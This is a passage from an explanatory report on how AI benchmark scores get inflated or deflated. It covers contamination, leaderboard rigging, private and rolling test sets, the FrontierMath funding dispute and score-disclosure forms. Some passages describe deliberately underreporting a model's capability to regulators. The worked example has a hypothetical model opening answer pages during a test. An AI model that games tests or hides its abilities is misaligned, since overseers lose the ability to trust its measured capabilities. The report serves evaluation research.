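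The experiment supports the assumptions about scores, but only within one family of models. Models from the same developer probably had similar practice before the experiment began, which may not be true of models from rival companies. Among rivals, a smaller model with better training data could learn faster than a larger one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the game also leaves out uncertainty about rivals and noise in the scores. Because of that noise, M could score above a slightly better model on B by luck.

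They also concede that tune-before-test may blur the difference between what a model can do and how well it adapts during evaluation. The tuned ranking may be more useful to a company that will fine-tune the model on its own work, but a company that will use M as delivered needs to know how M performs without tuning.

Designers can also change how much each item counts. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) models a designer who sets these weights while two labs compete for a prize. Both labs spend effort, but customers use only the winner's model, so each unit of effort yields half as much useful improvement as it would with one lab. The winner's score therefore overstates the benefit of encouraging a race.

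All of this assumes that the benchmark's designer is neutral. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that companies have an incentive to steer a benchmark's design towards their own strengths, for instance by funding the benchmark, and that this incentive grows with the stakes.

### How many tasks a developer would have to rig

Some benchmarks combine many tasks into one ranking, and a developer may need to raise its scores on only some of them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many. It treats training on the benchmark's own data, which is contamination rather than test-task training, as bribery in an election. Each task is a voter that ranks the models, and training on a task is like paying that voter to rank one model first.

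How much of a benchmark a developer must train on to take first place depends on how the benchmark combines its results. Suppose benchmark B had ten subjects with 50 items each, and model M scored 60% in every subject while the leading model scored 65%. If the ranking used the average score, M's developer would need to train on only two subjects, because scoring 100% on those two would raise M's average to 68%.

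The ranking could instead use the mean win rate, which is the share of rival models that a model beats in each subject, averaged across subjects. Suppose each model has 20 rivals, and that M beats 10 of them in every subject while the leader beats 18, including M. Training on a subject raises M from 10 wins to 20 in that subject and lowers the leader from 18 to 17. M's margin of victory makes no difference. After training on seven subjects, M would average 17.0 wins and the leader 17.3, so M's developer would have to train on eight of the ten subjects to overtake the leader.

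Gordienko and colleagues made the same calculation for two real leaderboards, taking each model in turn as the one a developer wants to put first. The table gives the number of tasks needed for the median model.

| Ranking rule | MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

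They also prove that, under mean win rate, choosing the cheapest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as the number of tasks grows. This offers weak protection in practice, because 24 tasks give only about 17 million possible sets, which a computer can check one by one, and quick approximate methods exist for larger benchmarks. A developer also doesn't need the cheapest set, only one it can afford. The counts in the table are better evidence of how hard a leaderboard is to manipulate.

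Those counts could be too high or too low, because the calculation assumes that training on one task leaves the scores on all the others unchanged. MMLU's 57 subjects are all multiple-choice, so practice in one could easily help in the rest, and a developer would then need fewer than the table shows. Training could also damage other skills, which would raise the number. The researchers also hold rival models fixed, whereas in Chen and colleagues' game the rivals respond.

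Mean win rate also has a drawback for buyers because it ignores the size of each win. A model that is slightly better at nine tasks and useless at the tenth can outrank one that is good at all ten.

### Whether competition makes models alike

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, find that models can end up with different strengths even if every developer trains for the same tests. In their theoretical model, each developer divides its investment between several skills, such as mathematics and coding, and tries to win as many comparisons with rival models as it can. Developers differ in how efficiently they turn investment into skill.

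Developers with similar efficiencies can end up with similar models, but developers with different strengths may specialise. One of the researchers' examples has two developers and two equally weighted skills, and each developer is four times as efficient at one skill as at the other. At equilibrium, each invests only in its stronger skill. Another unit of investment there would add 1/18 of a win, equal to its cost. A unit invested in the weaker skill would cost the same but add only 1/36.

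Developers with different strengths can still build similar models. In another example, two developers with very different efficiencies end up with almost identical profiles because both respond to the same weights.

The researchers also examined data from LM Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Developers improved most in the categories where they were behind, but kept their particular strengths. The best models became closer in overall performance, while usage spread across more developers.

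These findings are about variety and don't show that scores accurately reflect skill. The model of competition behind them assumes that every investment raises a real skill, so it leaves out training that helps only on the test. It also ties developers' rewards to the share of comparisons they win, which changes smoothly, instead of to their rank, which can jump. That is one reason it can have a stable equilibrium while Chen and colleagues' game has none. Both may describe part of the market. AI models can keep distinct strengths while their overall scores converge, and close scores make a small amount of benchmark-specific training worthwhile.

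### How the release date changes the incentive

In Chen and colleagues' game, the designer announces the benchmark before developers decide how to train. Developers are in the same position when a benchmark comes out while their model is still in training. M's developer had two months to write practice tasks in B's format. It would have had five months if B's makers had announced the format and published sample items in January.

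A model that finished training in March could not have been trained for benchmark B, which was released later. The timing therefore prevents that model from scoring higher by training for the test, which tune-before-test tries to prevent by removing the benefit of extra training. Newer benchmarks have this advantage whether or not any items leaked.

Testing a model on benchmarks released after its training still leaves developers ways to improve their reported results. Many new benchmarks resemble old ones, so a developer can prepare for the type before the benchmark exists. For example, developers know that next year's AIME will again consist of short mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A developer can also adjust the harness after training ends and choose which results to publish. If a model and its closest rival are equally good on 20 new benchmarks, chance alone will put the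 model ahead on about ten, and a launch post with only those ten would make it look consistently better.

The publication date means even less for a company's own internal benchmarks. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 gave a score of 73.1% on a new internal coding benchmark, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. The announcement didn't include results for other companies' models or describe how OpenAI had built or checked the tasks. OpenAI could have been using the benchmark throughout training, even though outsiders first heard of it at the launch.

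Once customers start comparing scores on B, every developer has a reason to prepare its next model for that benchmark. A rise in scores from one generation to the next is therefore harder to interpret than the first set of scores. M's successor may do better on B because it is a better model, because its developer prepared it for B, or both.

### When a high score brings restrictions

So far a high score has been good for the developer, but the incentive reverses if a high score triggers a delay, extra safeguards or a ban. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits of this kind for the whole industry. According to the summary in Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each lab would adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand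 and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of *T* tokens, it is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | preceding text)

and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that predicts better has a lower loss, so a limit on capability is a floor under the loss. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

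Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit, which are listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the loss by altering the training setup or the format of the evaluation. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

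The first drawback is clear from figures that oaoage gives for OpenAI's models, alongside an index of overall capability, the AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, but o1 is 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but is 12 points below o3 on the index. A loss floor of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly equal losses, with index values of 130, 133 and 140.

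These comparisons are strong evidence against using loss alone, though Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. Both sides work for companies that the limits would apply to, so neither is neutral. Each lab also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the values.

Under a limit of this kind, the usual sources of error hurt the developer instead of helping it. If the text used to measure loss leaked into training, the model would predict it unusually well and appear closer to the limit than it was, so the developer would have a reason to find and remove the leak. The greater danger is that a developer makes its model look weaker than it is.

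The same could happen with B. Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 63%. M's developer could test ten equally good variants and report the lowest score instead of the highest. If that score were 62% and the variants' errors were independent, M's true accuracy would be about 65.3%, above the threshold. The developer could also choose a poor harness, a low effort level or a short time limit. A late release date would not prevent this, because a model can do badly on questions it has never seen.

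Tune-before-test might help here too, because practice on the task would bring out some of the ability a developer had left undeveloped. It would not help with a harness that limits the model's performance, so a regulator would have to choose the harness rather than leave that to the developer.

A company may also want a high score to show customers and a low one to show regulators. Buyers look at benchmark scores and rarely at loss, so a limit on loss alone would let a developer sell a much stronger model without appearing to approach the limit, as the figures for GPT-4o and o1 suggest. According to oaoage, Kaplan proposes combining several measures instead: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. If overall capability were measured with the same benchmarks that appear in launch posts, a developer that held its score down would risk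 losing customers. This deterrent would work only if the regulator and the customers saw results from the same version of the model, run with the same harness.

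## Choosing how to release, run and report a benchmark

Because benchmark B is public, anyone can check its items for errors, but developers can also train on them and models can look them up. If B's makers plan a second edition, they have to decide who may see the items, who will run the tests, and what information must come with each score.

### Five ways to release the items

Answers can reach a model through the test item itself (direct), the item's source (derivative), a later event (temporal), the pattern of the items (distributional) or a lookup during the test (acquired). The table compares five benchmark designs by which of these routes they block.

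| Design | Routes it closes | Main cost | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public set | None for models trained after its release | Loses value with each new generation of models | Every item and answer |
| Private set | Direct, and lookups of the answer file, while secrecy holds | The host has to run every test | Sample items and the host's description |
| Rolling set | Direct, for models trained before the items came out | Constant work, and few recent items | Each batch, once it is public |
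| Generated items | Direct, and sometimes derivative and temporal | A narrow range of tasks | The generator and its output |
| Questions with no known answer | Direct, derivative, temporal and acquired | Waiting for the answer | Dated answers and later outcomes |

None of the designs closes the distributional route, because a developer can always practise on items of the same type.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes a private benchmark that tests grammar and translation in 30 languages, with results for 53 models on a public leaderboard. The test items are secret, and the only released examples don't count towards the score. But testing a hosted model still sends the items to its developer's servers. The leaderboard's host should also limit what developers can learn from repeated scores, for example with the Ladder algorithm.

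### Adding new items regularly

A rolling benchmark keeps adding dated items, so an evaluator can restrict each model's score to items dated after its training. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from sites such as LeetCode. LiveBench also covers mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles, and SWE-rebench draws on recent GitHub issues.

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) object to this design in *AntiLeakBench* because newly published questions may rest on old knowledge and the updates often take a lot of human work. A rolling benchmark becomes an ordinary public set once the updates stop, and they mention two, RealTimeQA and KoLA, whose makers had barely updated them recently.

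Having few recent items also limits the precision of a score. Suppose the second edition of B added 40 items a month from July. If an evaluator tested model M at the end of August, only 80 items would be newer than its training. At an accuracy of 62%, the standard error would be 5.4 points, compared with 2.2 for the original 500 items. Waiting for more items would make the score more precise, but M might have a successor by then.

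### Generating items from new or invented facts

Automatic generation makes updates cheaper. AntiLeakBench builds questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts with start and end dates:

1. Find a fact that changed after the model's cutoff. For example, the footballer Lionel Messi's team changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in July 2023.
2. Find a version of the relevant Wikipedia article from after the change, and check that its summary mentions both the player and the new team.
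3. Fill in a question template ("What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?") and supply the article as context.
4. For harder versions, add irrelevant articles or ask a question that needs two facts, such as who coaches Messi's team.

Human checkers judged about 97% of the answers correct. Updating the benchmark takes only a new copy of Wikidata and another run of the software.

Wu, Pan and colleagues call the items "strictly contamination-free", which is too strong. The method dates each fact by when it took effect, but the news may have come out earlier. Messi announced his move in early June 2023, more than a month before the start date in Wikidata. If a model's training data ended on 30 June, the software would treat the transfer as new, even though the data could have included the announcement. The method also relies on stated cutoffs, which may not account for later training.

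The models' accuracy generally fell on facts from after their cutoffs, which Wu, Pan and colleagues attribute to likely contamination of the older items. Some errors may instead come from outdated knowledge, because a model's memory agrees with the article it has to read on older facts but can conflict with it on newer ones. For example, the model may remember a player's club as Paris Saint-Germain when the article gives it as Inter Miami. The multiple-choice version includes the old answer as an option, so an evaluator can count these errors.

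In *Beyond Known Facts*, Amalvy and Huang (2026) avoid the problem of early news by using invented facts. Their software learned rules from about 1.6 million dated facts, including people joining and leaving organisations, and used the rules to predict plausible facts for 2026. A filter removed predictions that made no sense, such as a city having a doctoral adviser. A language model then wrote texts describing the remaining facts, and the system being tested has to extract the facts from those texts.

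The predictions don't have to come true, because the right answer is whatever the text says. The resulting dataset, YAGO 2026, has about 4,200 facts. The extraction system that Amalvy and Huang tested did worse on it than on known facts. They think this confirms contamination, but texts about invented events may also be harder to interpret. The dataset is public, so models trained later can learn it, but anyone can use the released code to generate another with later dates.

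This approach suits tasks where the text contains the answer. It wouldn't work for bug fixes or medical diagnoses, where the answer has to be right in the real world.

### Asking questions that nobody can answer yet

ForecastBench collects forecasts of events that have not happened and scores them once the outcomes are known, so there is no answer to memorise or look up at the time of the test. Outsiders can check a score by comparing the dated forecasts with public outcomes. But if B's second edition included a December question about how a court would rule in March, nobody could score it until March. The score would also measure only forecasting skill.

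Unsolved mathematics problems offer similar protection without the fixed wait. The Open Problems part of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* began with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. One is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular symmetry group. Nobody had found such a polynomial when the set came out, but a short program can check whether a proposed one works.

The protection isn't complete, because an overlooked paper may already contain most of a solution. Some of the problems may also have no solution, though Epoch AI aimed for ones that their contributors thought were at least 80% likely to be solvable. Epoch AI removes a problem once someone solves it, since later models could look up the answer. The set can therefore show that AI has solved a problem of a certain difficulty, but it can't rank models fairly.

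In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham describes a larger set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. The statements are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, so no expert has to mark the answers.

### Whether private sets last longer

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that private benchmarks stay useful for longer than public ones, although hosting a private set costs more than publishing one. The study covered 60 text-only benchmarks, 56 public and 4 private. Many came from a review of 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025.

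They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and their scores are close to the highest level observed. To measure this, they compared the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here *n* is the number of items. The index *S* is near 1 when the top five scores are too close to tell apart, and a value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated. Public and private benchmarks had similar values of *S*.

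However, four private benchmarks are far too few for a useful comparison. If we picked four of the 60 benchmarks at random, there would be about a 6% chance that none was highly saturated. So even if none of the private benchmarks had been highly saturated, that would have been weak evidence that secrecy helps.

The index also depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. An ordinary standard error would divide by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √*n* so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. If the best model on B scored 62% and the fifth best 55%, their formula would give *S* = 0.80, which is high saturation. The ordinary standard error would give *S* = 0.006, in the lowest of their five categories. When they tried both versions on the real benchmarks, the order stayed similar, but only 18% remained in the same category.

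They also found that larger benchmarks were less saturated. This is partly a result of the formula, in which a larger *n* lowers *S* for the same scores. The index also ignores how high the scores are, so five models bunched at 20% would count as saturated too. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

Even a much larger study with the same result would not show that secrecy is useless, because real progress also saturates tests. Suppose five models can do 95% of the tasks in a private set and score 95% on it. Five weaker models that had memorised a public set could get the same scores. The index would be the same in both cases, but only the scores on the private set would accurately measure what the models can do. Contamination can even lower the index if one model has trained on the answers and the others haven't.

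Akhtar and colleagues say that saturation is a problem only when it doesn't reflect mastery of the task. Their advice not to rely on secrecy alone is sound, since secrecy leaves most of the routes open. They also recommend larger or harder tests, regular updates, and rules set in advance for when to revise or retire a benchmark.

### Who paid for FrontierMath and who held the answers

How much protection a private set gives depends on who can see it. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI announced in November 2024, is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished. A month later, OpenAI said its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems, when most rival models scored about 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch AI did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until around that time.

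Epoch AI published the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in January 2025, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a different arrangement for Tier 4, a later set of 50 research-level problems, two of which are public.

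| Problems | Who has the statements | Who has the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| About 250 of the original 300 | Epoch AI and OpenAI | Epoch AI and OpenAI |
| Holdout set of 50 | Epoch AI and OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| 28 private Tier 4 problems | Epoch AI and OpenAI | Epoch AI and OpenAI |
| 20 private Tier 4 problems | Epoch AI | Epoch AI |

Many of the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems had not known about OpenAI's role. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said the contract had barred the organization from disclosing OpenAI's funding or its access to the data. Besiroglu called the lack of transparency a mistake. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch AI did not do so consistently.

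OpenAI said that it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI also had a verbal agreement with Epoch AI not to train on the problems. Outsiders could not verify either claim. The holdout set would have allowed a test, but Epoch AI was still finishing it in January.

The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would also see the statements of the holdout problems. This is a weakness, because a developer with the statements could pay mathematicians to solve them or write similar problems for training. But a developer also receives the statements when someone tests its hosted model, so withholding them from OpenAI would have fully protected them only until the first test of an OpenAI model.

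### Two scores for o3

Epoch AI published its own test of o3 in April 2025, after OpenAI had released the model, and found a score of about 10%. *Nobody's Perfect* quotes Epoch AI as saying that OpenAI's result may have differed because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, more computation per question or a different selection of problems. The older version of the benchmark had 180 problems and the newer one 290.

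Problem selection probably can't account for the whole difference. A score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 right answers. Even if the newer set included all 180 older problems, and all 29 right answers were to those problems, o3 would have scored only 16% on the older version.

The computing budget and the model itself are more likely causes. OpenAI had attributed its 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings". Its December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and product use.

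The gap is therefore not good evidence that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath, but it does show why a score should be reported with the model version and computing budget. Without those details, readers could expect the released o3 to solve 25% of the problems, which it did not.

Tier 4 allows a more direct check, because OpenAI has only some of the problems. Its GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 private problems in at least one of two runs. It solved three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%) and five of the 20 that OpenAI didn't have (25%). This is the opposite of what we would expect if access had helped, but if the eight solved problems had fallen at random, at least five would have been in the withheld set about 18% of the time. Eight problems are too few to rule out a moderate advantage from access.

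### Errors in the private problems

Secrecy also made it harder to find errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

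After a human review, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 in June. It fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Of the remaining 338 problems, 12 are public. Outsiders with access to the rest might have found some of these errors sooner, although mistakes in the 2025 physics Olympiad went unnoticed even after publication.

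Epoch AI has changed some of its arrangements since 2025. It promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they take part. Its *Our Funding* page lists $70,000 from the foundation Coefficient Giving for improvements to FrontierMath. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, paid for Open Problems. Epoch AI charges a fee to use the programs that check the solutions, but it has committed to offering access on uniform terms and never exclusively. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the main benchmark.

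B's makers can avoid most of these problems by publishing who paid for the second edition, who can see its items and answers, and who ran each test. If a developer pays, the makers can withhold part of the set from it and report scores on that part separately. They also need to finish the withheld part before the developer announces a score.

### Several levels of secrecy at ARC Prize

The ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, whose best-known tasks are puzzles that require working out a rule from a few coloured grids. It groups the tasks by how widely they may be shared. For ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, it published a training set and 120 evaluation tasks and withheld two more sets of 120 each.

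The foundation uses one withheld set, which it calls semi-private, to test commercial models on their developers' servers, where some exposure of the tasks is unavoidable. It keeps the other for a Kaggle competition where entries run without internet access, so no developer receives the tasks.

Several sets make it possible to check for leaks. If the sets are equally hard, a model that does much better on the public tasks was probably trained on them or on something similar. But with 120 tasks in each set and accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 13 points in each direction, so the comparison would detect a large leak but not a small one.

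B's makers could copy this design by publishing 200 new items, using 300 to test hosted models, and keeping another 300 for models they can run on their own computers. Developers of closed models rarely share their weights, so the most secure items would mainly test open models.

### Benchmarks from companies that sell training data

Some benchmarks come from companies that also sell data to AI developers. Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro, and M-GATE comes from TrainAI, the AI data business of the language services company RWS.

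M-GATE needed professional linguists for languages as different as Finnish, Kinyarwanda and Dzongkha, and a language services company can find them more easily than most research groups. But a company that sells data for improving a skill may benefit when a test shows that models lack it.

M-GATE's main finding is of this kind. Models that translated competently did little better than chance at spotting grammatical errors. The best scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linguists had kept the sentences that current models found hardest. This makes the test better at distinguishing the strongest models, but the scores are lower than those models would get on ordinary errors. Burkert and colleagues disclose the selection, so readers can allow for it, but outsiders can't judge whether the sentences are fair because the items are private.

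A data supplier can also help its customers without leaking anything. If the same writers follow the same guidelines for the test and the training data, customers' models will train on data that closely resembles the test. Neither of these risks is evidence that RWS or Scale AI did anything wrong. A supplier could reduce them by using separate staff, naming the developers that buy similar data, and letting an independent expert examine a sample of the private items.

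### Developers' internal benchmarks

The developer fills all three roles when it tests its own model on a benchmark that nobody else can run. OpenAI did this with its internal coding benchmark for GPT-5.5, and Ganhotra lists other cases. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 included scores on an internal coding evaluation, with Anthropic's previous model as the only comparison. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, led its May 2026 announcement of Composer 2.5 with results on its own benchmark, CursorBench.

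Internal benchmarks can be very useful to the companies that build them. Their tasks may resemble customers' work more closely than those in public benchmarks, and secrecy keeps the answers off the web. But outsiders can't check the tasks or the scoring, so they have only the company's claim about its own product. The company could address this by letting an outside evaluator run the benchmark on the company's model and on competitors' models.

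### An audit trail for each score

Ganhotra argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail, including a leaderboard for an internal benchmark. The trail should report:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- any details that the tests require but the task descriptions leave out
- what the makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark

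For coding benchmarks, the second item would help other evaluators leave out tasks like the faulty ones in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

The second score could be very different from the first. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of HumanEval and MBPP by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, in which models did better on the items most similar to their pretraining data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Common tasks are probably also easier, so not all of these gaps come from exposure.

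### A form with four fields

The form that Angulo and colleagues propose belongs to a single score rather than to a benchmark, because lookups can differ from one run to the next. It has four fields:

1. **Strata:** results for separate groups of items, with the size of each group and an interval for its score.
2. **Elicitation budget:** the harness and its version, the computing budget, the number of attempts, and how the evaluator combined them.
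3. **Contamination controls:** an entry for each of the five routes, which can be "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".
4. **Regeneration:** whether the makers have published a procedure for producing new items of the same kind.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath page includes much of the information required for the second field. It links to the code and gives the full prompt, the limit of one million tokens per problem, and the 30-second limit on each use of the programming tool.

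In the third field, an evaluator may mark the distributional route as controlled only after testing the model on altered items, such as ones with new names and numbers, and reporting the difference in scores. The evaluator may mark lookups as controlled only after separately monitoring the boundary of the test environment. Telling the model not to look for answers isn't enough.

An "unknown" entry should come with a reason. The information may be impossible to obtain, the evaluator may not have checked, or the developer may be keeping it confidential. A completed form for M's first run on B might look like this:

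| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Strata | 400 items with older sources: 64% (59–69%). 100 items with newer sources: 54% (44–64%). Groups chosen after the test |
| Elicitation budget | Named harness and version, web search on, one attempt per item, token limit stated |
| Direct | Not controlled: B was public for two months of M's post-training |
| Derivative | Not controlled: 400 items have older sources |
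| Temporal | Unknown: the developer has not disclosed the dates of its post-training data |
| Distributional | Unknown: not checked |
| Acquired | Not controlled: M opened an answer page on 20 items |
| Regeneration | No procedure published |

None of these entries proves that the 62% is inflated, but a reader learns much more from them than from the score alone. They also show which work falls to the evaluator, such as testing altered items, and which questions only the developer can answer.

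### How much developers and evaluators disclose now

Angulo and colleagues used the form's fields to audit 20 evaluation papers and 21 documents from seven organisations. Two coders from outside the project looked at the first capability score in each of the 41 documents and recorded whether the document fully reported each field, mentioned it without enough detail or left it out.

The researchers excluded three documents and found that 39% of the rest reported results for separate groups of items. 13% fully stated the elicitation budget, 11% covered regeneration, and 5% gave a full account of direct contamination. Of the 21 documents about tests in which the model could have looked something up, one fully described its controls. No document addressed all five routes.

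The 13% figure understates how much the documents disclosed, because another 79% gave some information about the elicitation budget, though not enough to meet the standard. Looking only at the first score in a document may also miss a fuller account later on. System cards disclosed the least, which Angulo and colleagues attribute to the number of evaluations each card has to cover.

The percentages are also uncertain because the coders often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For the eight points, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35. When one coder coded five documents again, agreement with the earlier codes was 0.84.

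A kappa near zero can be misleading when nearly every document gets the same code. For derivative contamination, the coders agreed on 79% of documents, yet kappa was 0.00 because they recorded almost all of the documents as omitting it. This doesn't explain every low kappa, since the coders agreed on only 48% of documents for the elicitation budget. A researcher who had not coded any documents settled the disputed cases, so the 13% partly reflects that person's judgement.

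The finding that no document covers all five routes is more secure, because covering all five would require a document to describe its controls for derivative contamination, and none described them fully.

Many of the disagreements were about whether a point applied, including ten of the 18 remaining disagreements about lookups. An evaluator that fills in the form for its own test has an easier job than the coders, because it already knows the harness and the budget. But it still has to decide whether the model had any way to look something up. The researchers have since added rules for that decision but have not yet tested them.
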